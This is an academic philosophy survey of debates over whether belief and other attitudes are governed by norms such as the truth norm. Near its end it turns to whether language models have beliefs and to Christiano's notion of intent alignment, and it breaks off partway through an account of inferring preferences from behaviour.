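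Desire is a harder case. Sam wants it to be sunny in London, but it would not be rational for Sam to intend that it be sunny. Zangwill can say that a desire makes an intention rational only together with a belief that one can bring about what one wants, since he accepts that desires may need beliefs to make actions rational. But then a man who wants to poison his uncle, and believes he can, is to some extent rational in intending to do it. This resembles the bootstrapping that Bratman and Broome objected to. Broome avoided it by giving the requirement wide scope, but a wide-scope requirement applies to everyone, including people who have no such intention, so it doesn't come from having an attitude. Zangwill's best reply is that he is talking only about what is rational, and deliberately avoids saying that attitudes give people reasons.

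### The strong and weak versions

In 1998 Zangwill held a strong version of the view, on which having an attitude is the same thing as being subject to certain rational norms. By 2005 he had replaced it with a weak version:

Strong: to want something *is* to be subject to certain rational norms.

On the weak version of the view that desire is normative by nature, the nature of wanting something is not itself normative, but it is essential to wanting that this nature makes the person subject to certain norms.

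He changed his mind because we ordinarily think that people's attitudes explain why norms apply to them. A thirsty woman ought to intend to get some water because she wants some. If her wanting water were the same fact as her being subject to the norm, it couldn't explain why the norm applies to her.

The weak version requires more than that the norms always accompany the attitude. Two and two make four whenever someone wants water, but that is no part of what wanting water is. Zangwill therefore relies on Kit Fine's distinction between what a thing's nature consists in and what follows from that nature but is still essential to the thing. In 2005 he was puzzled about what an attitude's non-normative nature might be, and he left the question open.

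This brings him close to his opponents. Suppose wanting water is a disposition to act and feel in certain ways. An anti-normativist could accept this, and even that the norms always follow. They could disagree only about whether a full description of wanting has to mention those norms.

Zangwill nevertheless thinks his view rules out expressivism about rationality, such as Gibbard's. He argues that if plans and the other attitudes expressivists appeal to are normative by nature, expressivists have no non-normative starting point. He says this argument works for both versions of his view, but it seems much better suited to the strong one, because the weak version says that attitudes have a non-normative nature, and an expressivist can start from that.

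### Wedgwood on having a concept

Ralph Wedgwood's book *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) asks more of thinkers than Zangwill does. In Wedgwood's view, having an attitude or a concept consists partly in being disposed to think rationally with it. McPherson, in *Unnatural Normativity?*, sets out the argument, which for concepts goes roughly like this:

1. Which concepts someone has depends on her dispositions, perhaps together with those of her community.
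2. Nobody has a concept without being disposed to use it rationally in some way.
3. Someone could have a concept without being disposed to use it irrationally in any way.
4. Having a concept is an ability, and irrational dispositions are no part of an ability.
5. So rational dispositions alone determine which concepts she has.

For example, to have the concept *if*, a person must be disposed to infer from the beliefs "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" that the match is off.

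So far, an anti-normativist can agree that she is disposed to make this inference but deny that anything about the disposition is normative. Wedgwood replies that a rational person doesn't always make it. If she can see the players warming up, she should give up one of her two beliefs instead. There are countless other circumstances in which she shouldn't make the inference. Their common feature is that they defeat it, and that feature is normative. Someone with a separate disposition for each circumstance would have the right collection of them only by luck, and Wedgwood doubts that this would count as thinking rationally.

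He grants, however, that it may be possible in principle to specify every rational disposition in psychological terms, without mentioning norms. McPherson points out that this seems to allow that rationality is just having the right complex dispositions. An anti-normativist needs little more than that. The description would have to list a great many circumstances, but it still wouldn't mention norms.

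McPherson also gives two counterexamples to Wedgwood's account of concepts. Aphrodite has the rational disposition for using "or", but other dispositions always interfere with it, so she uses the word much as other people use "and". On Wedgwood's account she has the concept *or*, but it seems that she doesn't. Athena reasoned normally with "or" until a persuasive logician convinced her that one may infer "p or q" only if one accepts *both* p and q. She has trained herself to reason this way and defends it with clever but bad arguments. She still seems to have the concept and to be badly wrong about it, although she has lost the disposition that Wedgwood thinks essential.

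Wedgwood could say that Athena has the concept because she defers to her community, as the man with "arthritis" in his thigh defers to his doctor. But Athena needn't defer to anyone, and may insist on hearing a good argument first. Wedgwood also allows dispositions that only approximate the rational ones. That doesn't help, because Athena's use of "or" comes closer to the rational use of "and", and she doesn't mean *and*. McPherson suggests that irrational dispositions can help to give someone a concept if they fit intelligibly into the rest of her psychology and its history. If that is right, the fourth step of the argument fails.

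### Rey's objection from psychology

Wedgwood debated normativism with Georges Rey in a 2007 collection. Rey complains that normativists treat psychology unlike any other science. A biologist can find out whether fish sleep without judging whether anybody is good or rational, but if normativism is true, finding out whether a person *thinks* that fish sleep requires such a judgement. Opponents such as Rey also point to the mass of evidence that people reason badly.

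The evidence of bad reasoning counts most directly against views on which people must be largely rational to have attitudes. Gibson (2010) makes this objection to Davidson in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, a thesis that Rey supervised. Gibson describes a module, or separable component of the mind, that is modelled on Freud's id and deals with wishes by a kind of infantile wish-fulfilment, without following rational norms. Gibson argues that if such a module is even scientifically possible, then rationality can't be a precondition of having attitudes, so the argument doesn't depend on Freud being right about the id.

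Zangwill can accept all of this, since his norms apply even to people who never obey them. Wedgwood does require a disposition to be rational, so he replies that people can have a disposition without displaying it. Someone disposed to wear green may leave a green paisley shirt in the wardrobe because she is also disposed to avoid paisley. A vase wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though it won't break if dropped. Similarly, a person who reasons badly about the match may have the rational disposition while tiredness or wishful thinking interferes with it.

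This is a good answer to the claim that ordinary irrationality refutes normativism, but it makes Wedgwood's view depend on psychology after all. We can check that the vase is fragile by unwrapping it. Similarly, if people went on making the same mistake when rested, unhurried and with no stake in the answer, it would be hard to believe they had a hidden disposition to avoid it. Gibson's module is a harder case, because it may have no rational disposition at all. Wedgwood could say that the disposition must belong to the person, not to each part of her mind, though Gibson argues against setting modules aside like this.

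The reply also doesn't answer Rey's complaint about method. Even if Wedgwood is right about which dispositions give people their concepts, a psychologist can look for those dispositions without approving of them, just as Schroeder's engineer can sort cars by speed without caring about the law.

Zangwill has another reason to think that evidence from psychology is irrelevant. He thinks we ascribe attitudes mainly to work out what to think and do, and only secondarily to predict other people. He imagines a desert islander who has nobody to predict but still has to reason from her own attitudes, but he finds it hard to imagine people who ascribe attitudes to others and never reason themselves. However, the islander may think, "There is water by the rocks, so I'll go there." Her desire and belief guide her reasoning, but she hasn't ascribed either of them to herself. So the example doesn't show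 that we ascribe attitudes mainly in order to reason.

### Judgements that need support

In 2008 Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen used one of Zangwill's own principles, the "Because Constraint", to argue against normative essentialism. Under this constraint, if I say that a car is good, I must be prepared to mention something non-normative that makes it good, such as its efficient engine. If I said that nothing makes it good, it just is, you would suspect that I didn't understand the word "good".

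Steglich-Petersen, in *Against essential mental normativity again*, revised his two arguments in 2011. Both are aimed at the view that we know a priori, just from understanding what attitudes are, that they are subject to norms. He thinks that anyone who holds this must treat "She believes that the shop is open" as a normative judgement. Argument A is:

1. Anyone who makes a normative judgement must be prepared to support it with a non-normative judgement about what makes it true.
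2. So if ascriptions of attitudes are normative judgements, anyone who ascribes an attitude must be prepared to support the ascription in this way.
3. People who ascribe attitudes don't have to be prepared to do this.
4. So ascriptions of attitudes are not normative judgements.

We often ask people how they know what someone believes, which may make the third premise look false. Steglich-Petersen replies that we are then asking for evidence of the belief, not for what makes it true that the person has it. A footprint on a beach is evidence that somebody walked there, but it didn't make her walk there and doesn't explain why she did. Likewise, a woman's setting off for the shop is evidence that she believes it is open, but doesn't make it true that she believes this. We can ascribe the belief on that evidence, or on her word, without any view about what underlies it. Many people think that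 the mind can survive the destruction of the body, and though they may be wrong, they understand perfectly well what a belief is.

Argument B concerns what we say when we call someone irrational:

1. Anyone who makes a normative judgement must be prepared to support it with a non-normative judgement about what makes it true.
2. Judgements about rationality are normative.
3. So anyone who makes a judgement about rationality must be prepared to support it with a non-normative judgement.
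4. Ascriptions of attitudes are sometimes all the support that a judgement about rationality needs.
5. So ascriptions of attitudes are not normative judgements.

Suppose I call a man irrational and you ask why. I answer that he believes the shop is open and also believes that it is closed. That answer seems to be enough. If it were itself normative, I would still owe you a non-normative explanation.

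Steglich-Petersen had originally written only that ascriptions of attitudes can support judgements about rationality. Daniel Laurier objected that if this meant *non-normative* support, the premise assumed the conclusion, and if it meant any kind of support, the conclusion didn't follow. The word "all" in the fourth premise is meant to answer this objection. But a normativist can question the new premise too. "We ought to let in some fresh air" is often a sufficient answer to "Why ought we to open the window?", although it is normative and needs support of its own. Similarly, we stop asking questions once we hear what the man believes, but this doesn't prove that no further support is needed.

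A later reply, *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments* (2020), challenges the Because Constraint, on which both arguments rely. It defends a view like Brandom's, on which to ascribe an attitude is to ascribe a commitment. It distinguishes commitments from obligations and argues that the constraint was never plausible for ascriptions of commitments. If that is right, both arguments fail. But the less commitments resemble obligations, the more a normativist has to explain what makes them normative.

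### An exception to Hume's law

On Zangwill's weak version, ascriptions of attitudes describe a non-normative state from which the norms follow, so they are not themselves normative judgements. He can therefore accept the conclusions of both arguments. Steglich-Petersen replies with a dilemma about how the norms follow.

If people could understand what attitudes are without knowing that the norms follow, someone could rationally deny that her beliefs and intentions placed any demands on her. Steglich-Petersen thinks the norms could then hardly be called rational requirements. But if anyone who understands what attitudes are can work out the norms, we can deduce a normative conclusion from non-normative premises, which violates Hume's law that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is".

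Zangwill accepts this and says that Hume's law has exceptions. He thinks that it holds for morality but not for rationality, and gives examples like these:

- A woman is angry with her neighbour but doesn't believe that he has done her any wrong. So she is irrational.
- A man intends an end and believes that something is a means to it. So, other things being equal, he rationally ought to intend the means.
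- Someone has a visual experience of a dagger. So, other things being equal, it would be rational for her to believe that there is a dagger.

Steglich-Petersen grants for the sake of argument that these inferences are valid, but suggests that Hume's law may have no exceptions because the conclusions aren't normative. "She is irrational" might only describe how her attitudes are related. This would remove a premise of Argument B, but he doesn't need it, because normative essentialism relies on rational requirements to make attitudes normative and would have no point if those requirements weren't normative themselves.

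He admits that he has not proved this, and aims only to put the burden of proof on Zangwill. Kolodny and Broome had already made it an open question whether rationality is normative. On Steglich-Petersen's own account, rational requirements on belief describe how to achieve belief's aim of being true, much as a manual describes how to keep an engine running. The usual arguments for Hume's law also make no distinction between moral judgements and others. On these arguments, for example, no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from premises that contain no such claim. If judgements about rationality are not about what ought to be, what is valuable, or what there is reason to do, it is hard to see in what sense they are normative.

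Finally, he argues that Zangwill needs to give independent evidence that judgements about rationality are normative, and to explain why they are exempt from a law that holds for all other normative judgements. He compares this to finding a white bird that looks like a raven when every raven so far has been black. We should check that it really is a raven before giving up the rule, and look for an explanation of its colour.

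Zangwill could say that he has defined his terms so that every norm comes with an "ought", and he doubts that it even makes sense, as he uses the words, to ask whether rationality is normative. But he would still have to show what kind of "ought" this is. Chess has an "ought" too, since we can deduce from the rules and the position on the board that a player ought to move her king. Nobody thinks this refutes Hume's law, because the "ought" only reports what the rules require. If the "ought" of rationality is like that, Zangwill's examples are unsurprising and an anti-normativist can accept them. If it has more authority, he has to show where the authority comes from, and saying that it comes from the nature of attitudes would assume the claim in dispute.

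So Zangwill bears the burden of proof, at least if he wants to use these inferences to save his view. This doesn't show that his view is false. Anyone who already has good grounds for thinking that people really ought to be rational could take the same inferences as evidence that Hume's law is too simple.

### Laurier's retreat to concepts

In *Intentional Normativism Meets Normative Supervenience and the Because Constraint*, Laurier (2011) defends normativism without claiming that attitudes are normative by nature. He holds that ascriptions of attitudes are normative judgements, so he can't use Zangwill's weak version to escape the two arguments. According to Steglich-Petersen, Laurier means that the *concepts* of belief, desire and so on are normative, and doesn't infer that the properties they stand for are normative too. Laurier also accepts that the Because Constraint may well be true.

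His best defence comes from Laurier's *What does intentional normativism require?*, which distinguishes two ways in which a judgement can be normative. "Socrates ought to wash the dishes" has normative *force*, because it can't be true unless somebody has an obligation, a permission or a reason. "If Socrates ought to wash the dishes, he will be late" has no normative force, since it may be true even if nobody ought to do anything. But it has a normative *subject-matter*, because nobody can understand it without the concept of "ought". Laurier argues that normativists need only show that ascriptions of attitudes have a normative subject-matter, whereas nearly everyone in the debate had asked whether they have normative force.

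This distinction weakens Steglich-Petersen's arguments. The Because Constraint is plausible for judgements with normative force, such as "This is a good car", but much less plausible for the conditional about Socrates, which may be true simply because washing up takes a long time. If "She believes that the shop is open" is normative only in its subject-matter, it may need no special support, and it could also be enough to support calling someone irrational.

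Laurier still has to show that the concept of belief involves an "ought" at all. We might try to show this from what ascriptions of attitudes imply. If Socrates believes that the dishes are dirty and wants them clean, he seems to have some reason to wash them. But Laurier points out that this could show that the concept of wanting is normative if the concept of believing is not, or the reverse, but not that both are normative. He adds that all such tests depend on Hume's law. If an "ought" can follow from purely non-normative premises, as Zangwill believes, then an ascription could imply an "ought" without being normative.

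Even if Laurier could complete the argument, an anti-normativist about the attitudes themselves could accept it, as with Gibbard's view of meaning.

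## Whether correctness is a norm at all, 2009 to 2026

Critics of the truth norm had mostly asked how to get from "correct" to "ought", or whether the norm is part of what belief is. Some philosophers object more radically, accepting that a belief is correct if and only if it is true but denying that this is a norm. Engel observed in 2007 that these philosophers accept a close connection between belief and truth and deny only that it is normative.

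### Correctness as sorting

For Fred Dretske, and later for Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, "correct" here only sorts beliefs into true ones and false ones. Their case comes to this:

1. A belief has a content, and the content is true or false.
2. So we can sort beliefs by whether their contents are true, without appealing to any norm.
3. "A belief is correct if and only if it is true" just gives the true ones a second name.
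4. So it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have true beliefs rather than false ones.

Calling something "correct" does not by itself imply an "ought", which is easy to miss because the word sounds like approval. Suppose the combination to my neighbour's safe is the sum of 68 and 57. If I tell a burglar the sum, he has the correct combination, but he ought not to have it.

Engel calls this the triviality objection, because it makes the truth norm a norm in name only. Pereira (2025), in *O problema da ausência de orientação da norma da verdade em crenças*, explains how Engel uses an archer, borrowed from Ernest Sosa, to separate two senses of "correct". An arrow that hits the target is a success, but the archer may have shot badly and hit it by luck. Assessing how well she shot therefore goes beyond sorting shots into hits and misses. The counterpart for belief is assessing how well someone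 formed the belief. The woman who believed without evidence that a certain horse would win is like an archer with a lucky hit. The comparison therefore supports norms about evidence better than it supports a norm of truth.

Normativists have a better reply in Speaks's example of a daydream that came true but was not a correct daydream. If "correct" meant only "has a true content", it would apply to daydreams and lucky guesses as readily as to beliefs, so the word means more than that. Dretske's side can answer that we reserve it for beliefs because we rely on beliefs when we act and when we tell one another things, so their truth usually matters to us. On that explanation, the norm comes from what people need beliefs for rather than from belief itself.

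### Where the "ought" comes from

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, develops this explanation. He doesn't deny that people often ought to seek the truth. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, it is worth his while to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing, and historians may value knowledge of the past for its own sake. But a moral duty to drive carefully doesn't show there is a special "automotive" kind of norm, and he thinks a doctor's duty to get things right doesn't show there is a special norm of belief either. He holds that every valid "ought" about belief comes from moral or personal value, or possibly from aesthetic value. By value he means what *is* valuable, which may differ from what the believer wants.

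Papineau denies that false beliefs are always wrong. He is answering the objection that a false belief is always a mistake, even when nothing of value depends on it. He could reply instead that something of value always does depend on it. In his view, if he has a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria, never acts on it and never tells anyone, he has done nothing wrong. Even if we have a standing moral duty to avoid error because we pass our beliefs on to others, it wouldn't cover someone marooned for life on a desert island, or a belief that its owner will always keep secret.

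Papineau's most striking example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. A simple test would detect it, but John feels well, is confident he doesn't have the disease, and never takes the test. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anybody. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong at all.

Yet we would call John's belief unjustified, which sounds like a criticism. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move "best", which assumes that winning is worthwhile. That assumption can be wrong, as when a father lets his daughter win. Similarly, "justified" and "evidence" belong to a practice that assumes error is worth avoiding. That assumption is usually right, but not in John's case.

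He also challenges his opponents to say how much a norm of belief would weigh. If John has a reason of this special kind to take the test, they need to explain how it compares with the distress the test would cause. We can rank errors by the harm they do, but Papineau has set that kind of badness aside, and it is hard to see what else would make one false belief worse than another. If the norm has no weight we can compare with anything, it is unclear how it bears on what John ought to do.

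A normativist could reply that people ought to keep promises even though we also can't say exactly how much a promise weighs against a friend's comfort. But with promises we can at least tell serious cases from trivial ones, and nobody has explained how to do this for false beliefs without mentioning what depends on them.

### The no-guidance objection

In 2009 Glüer and Wikforss argued that the truth norm can't guide people, as norms are supposed to. This argument is separate from their regress argument about rules that fix content. Suppose a woman indoors tries to follow the norm in its simple form, that she ought to believe that it is raining if and only if it is.

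1. A genuine norm can guide the people it applies to. It has the form "Do X when C".
2. To be guided by such a norm, she must first judge whether C holds.
3. Here C is that it is raining, so she must first judge whether it is raining.
4. To judge that it is raining is to form the belief that it is.
5. So by the time she can apply the norm, she already has the belief that the norm was supposed to guide.
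6. So the truth norm can't guide her in forming beliefs, and it isn't a genuine norm.

Whatever a person concludes, she will take the norm to require her to go on believing it. If she mistakes a lawn sprinkler for rain, the norm forbids her belief that it is raining, but she will think she is complying. The rule "Take an umbrella when it is raining" doesn't have this problem. To follow it she also needs a belief about the weather, but the rule then requires a further action.

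In 2010 Steglich-Petersen replied that the argument confuses the condition under which the norm recommends a belief with the state of mind someone must be in to apply the norm. The norm recommends believing that it is raining when it *is* raining, so it is not the empty advice to believe this when one already believes it. This is true, but as Pereira notes, Glüer and Wikforss never claimed that the norm is empty. Their objection is about timing, and the reply doesn't answer it, because the rain can affect the woman's use of the norm only through what she thinks about the weather.

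Papineau accepts that the truth norm gives no direct guidance, but he makes a more successful reply on its behalf. Someone who wants to avoid error can adopt other rules that help her do so, such as believing something only if she has considered the alternatives or only if her informants are experts. She can check whether she has followed these rules before she makes up her mind. Similarly, a punter can't follow the rule "Back the winning horse" by first picking out the winner, but the rule gives him a reason to study the horses' recent results.

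Steglich-Petersen returned to the argument in *The No Guidance Argument* (2013), where he objects that Glüer and Wikforss have much too narrow a view of how a norm can influence behaviour and misunderstand the point of the truth norm. They replied that his notion of guidance is too wide to be recognizable as guidance by a norm. They also asked how the truth norm could settle whether it, rather than some other norm, is the right one for belief.

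I think the punter example supports Steglich-Petersen on the first point, since it is natural to say that she studies the results because she is trying to back the winner. But she does so because she wants to win. Similarly, the woman who checks her sources may do so because she wants to be right, and a teleologist or Papineau can explain her behaviour by that goal. The appeal to indirect guidance meets the objection, but it gives us no reason to believe in a norm that applies to people whatever their goals.

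Engel's reply, published in 2013, is that the objection rests on three assumptions that Glüer and Wikforss haven't defended:

- A constitutive norm has to prescribe something.
- If a norm's wording gives no guidance, then the norm can't regulate anyone's thinking.
- A norm must motivate the people it applies to.

His reply to the second assumption extends the distinction he drew in 2007 between a norm and how it regulates belief. He now also separates the norm from the sentences philosophers use to express it. How people follow a norm is a question for psychology, and we can't infer the answer from the wording. The third assumption is a version of motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many moral philosophers reject this view, pointing to depressed or weak-willed people who know what they ought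 to do but feel no inclination to do it.

Pereira thinks that Engel is right about the second and third assumptions, but that neither side has won the dispute about the first. Norms intuitively prescribe, so Engel needs an argument that a norm of belief can be constitutive without prescribing anything, just as Glüer and Wikforss need one that it can't.

This assessment seems fair, but the reply to the third assumption is weaker than it looks, because a norm that people can follow may still fail to motivate some of them. Depressed people fail to follow norms that they could follow in better health, whereas Glüer and Wikforss argue that nobody could follow the truth norm directly.

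Giving up guidance also creates a problem for normativists. Papineau asks what it means for a norm to "govern" belief. If it means only that the norm applies to all believers, he could accept that, since it might always be morally valuable to have true beliefs. If normativists add that the norm is of a special kind, independent of other values, he thinks they are merely asserting what he denies. He concludes that they must say believers are sensitive to the norm, and that this sensitivity makes their states beliefs. If he is right, normativists need some form of guidance after all. Their one alternative is to argue that only a norm can explain some feature of belief, as Shah did with transparency.

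### Standards without authority

Even if truth is a standard built into belief, that may not give anyone a reason to meet it. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that etiquette applies even to people who don't care about it, but that someone may reasonably ask why she should follow it. In Richard Joyce's example, Celadus, an unwilling gladiator, has lost his sword and is about to die. The rules of combat forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes. He would break the rules by throwing it, but it would be strange to think that he has any reason not to.

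In 2016 Cyrille Côté-Bouchard argued that the nature of belief can't give norms of belief more authority than this. He considered three things philosophers might mean by saying that belief by nature aims at truth.

They might mean that the function of beliefs is to be true, as the function of livers is to filter blood. But a function alone gives nobody a reason, as Jarvis accepted in the case of a machine built for torture. We have reason to look after our livers because illness is bad for us.

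They might mean that believers themselves want the truth, but believers often don't. Suppose a fan has recorded a football match and hopes to watch it that evening, but sees the score in a newspaper on the bus. She immediately believes that her team lost, although she didn't want to know.

Finally, they might mean that a norm of truth is part of what belief is. Then a false belief is incorrect in the way that repeating a number in a sudoku column is, and one can still ask why that matters. If we instead say that the norm has authority by its nature, we have assumed the authority without explaining it.

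A natural reply is that people can stop playing sudoku but can't stop having beliefs. Côté-Bouchard answers that being unable to avoid something is not a reason to do it well. Besides, although a person needs some beliefs in order to act, she can act well even if some of them are false. Papineau makes a similar point about matching beliefs to evidence. He is willing to grant that people can't help trying to do this, and he thinks evolution built us this way because beliefs help us to act successfully only if they respond to the world and not to our wishes. But evolution also made us blink when something flies towards our eyes. If you could win a bet by keeping your eyes open, and nothing would hurt you, you would still blink, but it wouldn't follow that you ought to.

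Papineau also imagines a community of "schmelievers". Their states track the truth, come from perception and guide action just as our beliefs do, but they have no general practice of requiring one another to be right. They take care over medicine and bridges, where errors do harm. But he thinks a schmeliever who is wrong about the number of blades of grass on a lawn has done nothing wrong. Even if our word "belief" applies only to people who are sensitive to a norm of truth, it follows only that schmelievers don't have "beliefs" in our sense, and we would still need a reason to think that they ought to be more like us.

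These arguments show that we can't get an authoritative "ought" just by analysing belief. They don't refute normativism itself, since a norm could be part of what belief is and have no more authority than the rules of sudoku. Other critics think the norm is unnecessary. Schnurr (2017), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that a descriptive theory of belief can explain what normativists use the norm to explain. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini opposes normativism for mental attitudes generally in *Against normativism about mental attitudes* (2021).

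### Practical and moral reasons for belief

Normativists might look for authority in reasons for belief. Evidence that it is raining seems to count in favour of believing that it is, much as a friend's need counts in favour of helping her. Glüer and Wikforss are not persuaded that distinctions from moral philosophy carry over to belief in this way, or that reasons for belief become normative through their connection with justification.

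If reasons for belief are like reasons for action, it is hard to see why evidence should be the only kind. John would be happier if he went on believing that he is healthy, so he seems to have a practical reason to believe it. There may be moral reasons too. Rima Basu argued in 2019 that people can wrong one another by what they believe. Suppose a manager believes, purely from statistics, that a newly married employee will soon leave to have children. The employee may feel wronged even if the manager never acts on the belief and it turns out to be true, and so meets the truth norm.

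The usual reply is that John has a reason to *avoid the test*, which is an action. Papineau agrees that John can't just decide to believe that he is healthy. All of Papineau's examples are of people who control which evidence they get, not people who ignore evidence they already have. So John's case is compatible with the view that once someone has the evidence, only the evidence bears on what to believe.

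The manager's case is harder, because the complaint is about the belief itself. A normativist can say that the manager failed to meet a norm of evidence, because statistics about other people weren't good enough evidence about this employee, or that the fault was moral, because the manager should have thought of her as an individual. If the fault was moral, people can be at fault for true beliefs for ordinary moral reasons, as Papineau would expect.

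### Hanson on ways of escaping a norm

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, agrees that chess gives nobody a reason to checkmate, but holds that some constitutive norms do give reasons. She begins by returning to Leite's example of a convention centre, where a person may ignore the evidence about the next visitor's dog but may not believe a contradiction.

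Hanson argues that a mere lack of authority in norms of belief would not explain the convention centre case. Someone who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner where etiquette forbids them has done something wrong by the standards of etiquette, even if it doesn't matter much. The person at the convention centre hasn't done anything wrong even by the standards of good thinking, and it would be odd to call her a bad thinker for all the trivial truths she had never bothered to believe. A lack of authority would also excuse contradictions as much as omissions.

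Hanson also doubts that we can explain the asymmetry by saying that no norm ever requires us to form a belief. Someone who is curious whether the next visitor will have a dog, sees the same evidence and still forms no belief seems to be at fault. Hanson explains the asymmetry by saying that norms of belief govern the activity of considering a particular question. A chess player who is playing several games at once can escape a duty to move her queen by leaving that one game. Similarly, a thinker can escape a duty to form a belief about the dog by not considering the matter. But anyone who forms a contradictory belief is already considering the question, so she can't escape that way.

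There are therefore two ways in which someone can escape a norm. She may be outside its jurisdiction, so that it doesn't apply to her, or it may apply to her but have no authority of its own. Hanson places some familiar norms like this:

| | Authority of its own | No authority of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Applies whatever one is doing | Morality | Etiquette, fashion |
| Applies only during an activity | Belief | Chess, sudoku |

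Hanson sees no good argument for assuming that the two kinds of escape always go together, as they do with chess norms. If moral norms can have authority as a matter of basic fact, as many moral philosophers think, she doesn't see why some constitutive norms couldn't have it too.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from chess that constitutive norms can't have authority. But it doesn't show that norms of belief have authority, and Hanson says she hasn't argued that they do. The asymmetry can't show it either, because chess has the same asymmetry, but its norms have no authority. Papineau could accept her whole account of when norms of belief apply, and add that believing a contradiction about blades of grass is a fault only in the sense that missing a checkmate is. Côté-Bouchard's conclusion is also unaffected, since if the authority is a basic fact, the nature of belief doesn't explain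 it.

Another remaining difficulty is that belief is a state, not an activity. A man may have believed for years that his aunt was born in 1950, that his father was born in 1951, and that his aunt is two years older than his father, without ever putting these beliefs together. He seems to be breaking a norm against inconsistent beliefs even while he is thinking about something else. If the norm applies only while he considers the question, he escapes it just by not thinking about it, and norms against bad beliefs are easier to escape than Hanson suggests. If the norm applies to him anyway, it doesn't govern only the activity of considering a question.

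### Language models as a test case

Philosophers now also argue about whether large language models have beliefs. In *AI, LLMs, and the Normativity of Belief* (2026), Flowerman divides theories of belief into three groups. On the first, there are no norms of belief in any sense. On the second, which she calls mere constitutivism, there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. On the third, normativism, the norm is something stronger. She argues that if mere constitutivism or normativism is right, language models, given their structure, can't have attitudes like beliefs or intentions.

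This conclusion is bold because it is supposed to follow even from a norm with no more authority than a rule of sudoku. The models' mistakes can't establish it, because a constitutive norm has to be in force but need not be obeyed. Nor is it enough that developers first train the models to predict text. Jarvis's mousetrap ought to catch mice because its makers wanted it to, and developers who later train a model to answer accurately may give its internal states a purpose in the same way.

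It would be easier to conclude that language models lack beliefs if believers had to be sensitive to the norm as a norm. But that condition probably excludes squirrels and toddlers too, and many people would sooner give it up than deny that a toddler has beliefs. Conversely, good independent evidence that language models have beliefs would count against any theory on which they couldn't.

Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that coherence norms, such as the one against believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, apply to some language models and not to others. Producing both statements is a failure if the model's states are supposed to represent how things are, but not if the model only continues text in the style of its sources and those sources disagree. A normativist needs a distinction of this kind, because a model can produce contradictory sentences without having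 contradictory beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like. They draw on the way decision theorists measure people's beliefs, though they think that measuring belief in a language model differs in important respects. Their four criteria are roughly these:

- Accuracy: the representation is generally right on matters where we would expect the model to be.
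- Coherence: the model's representations fit together, so that it doesn't treat a statement and its denial as both true.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the representation affects what the model does.

None of these requires a norm to be in force. Even coherence is a pattern the representations have to fit, like Davidson's rule for rods.

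In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. They applied the probes to the main stream of activity that runs through a model and to single attention heads, the small components that move information between words.

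Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the condition of use, because their later behaviour reliably changed when the researchers pushed their internal activity in the direction that a probe had picked out. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads.

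Mendozza and Søgaard take these results to support the view that language models can have attitudes according to some standard theories. One such theory is minimal functionalism, on which a belief is, roughly, any state that plays a certain basic role in producing behaviour. Other recent accounts also make no appeal to norms. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, address the question by examining a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that what someone believes is settled by their actual and possible behaviour and conscious experience, whatever the underlying machinery. He thinks robots and language models may soon count as having beliefs.

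Moderate coherence is a weak objection to any of these accounts, since people's beliefs are only moderately coherent too. A normativist can accept all the experimental results and say that the models are schmelievers: their states carry information and guide what they do, but no norm of truth applies to them. To make this more than a choice of words, she would have to say what the models lack. She can't point to their structure alone, because on some normativist views a norm applies to someone when others hold her to it. People correct chatbots that get things wrong, and the chatbots often revise their answers. Brandom or McGeer would want to know whether the model is accepting the correction, as a beginner at chess does, or merely producing a different sentence. Probing the model's representation of truth before and after the correction could show whether the representation had changed,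 but not whether the model had treated its first answer as a mistake.

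## Inferring what a user wants from behaviour, from 2018

A chatbot can't help its users without some way of finding out what they desire and intend. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP.

Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, although she prefers oranges. In what philosophers call the *de dicto* sense, the assistant is trying to do what she wants, because its aim is to do whatever she wants. In the *de re* sense it isn't, because she wants oranges and it isn't trying to get them. Christiano means the *de dicto* sense, so an aligned assistant can be mistaken about its user. It would also try to do what she wants when deciding whether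 to ask her about the fruit, and that decision depends on how much the fruit matters to her and how annoying she would find the question.

Christiano thought "what the user wants" was even harder to make precise than "trying", and he counted making it precise as part of the alignment problem. Suppose an assistant assumes that its user always chooses what she likes least. She buys oranges, so it brings her apples. In the *de dicto* sense it is still trying to do what she wants, but she would have trouble telling it apart from one working against her.

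### Planners and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much of a given reward as it can. Researchers in *inverse* reinforcement learning start from someone's behaviour and look for the reward she seems to be pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at a conference the following year, asked whether this is possible when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe her using three things:

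- Her policy, π, is what she would do in each situation.
- Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much she wants it.
- Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her good sense and all her biases.

A planner p, which maps reward functions to policies, and a reward function R fit a user's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer can't help the observer choose between the pairs that fit.

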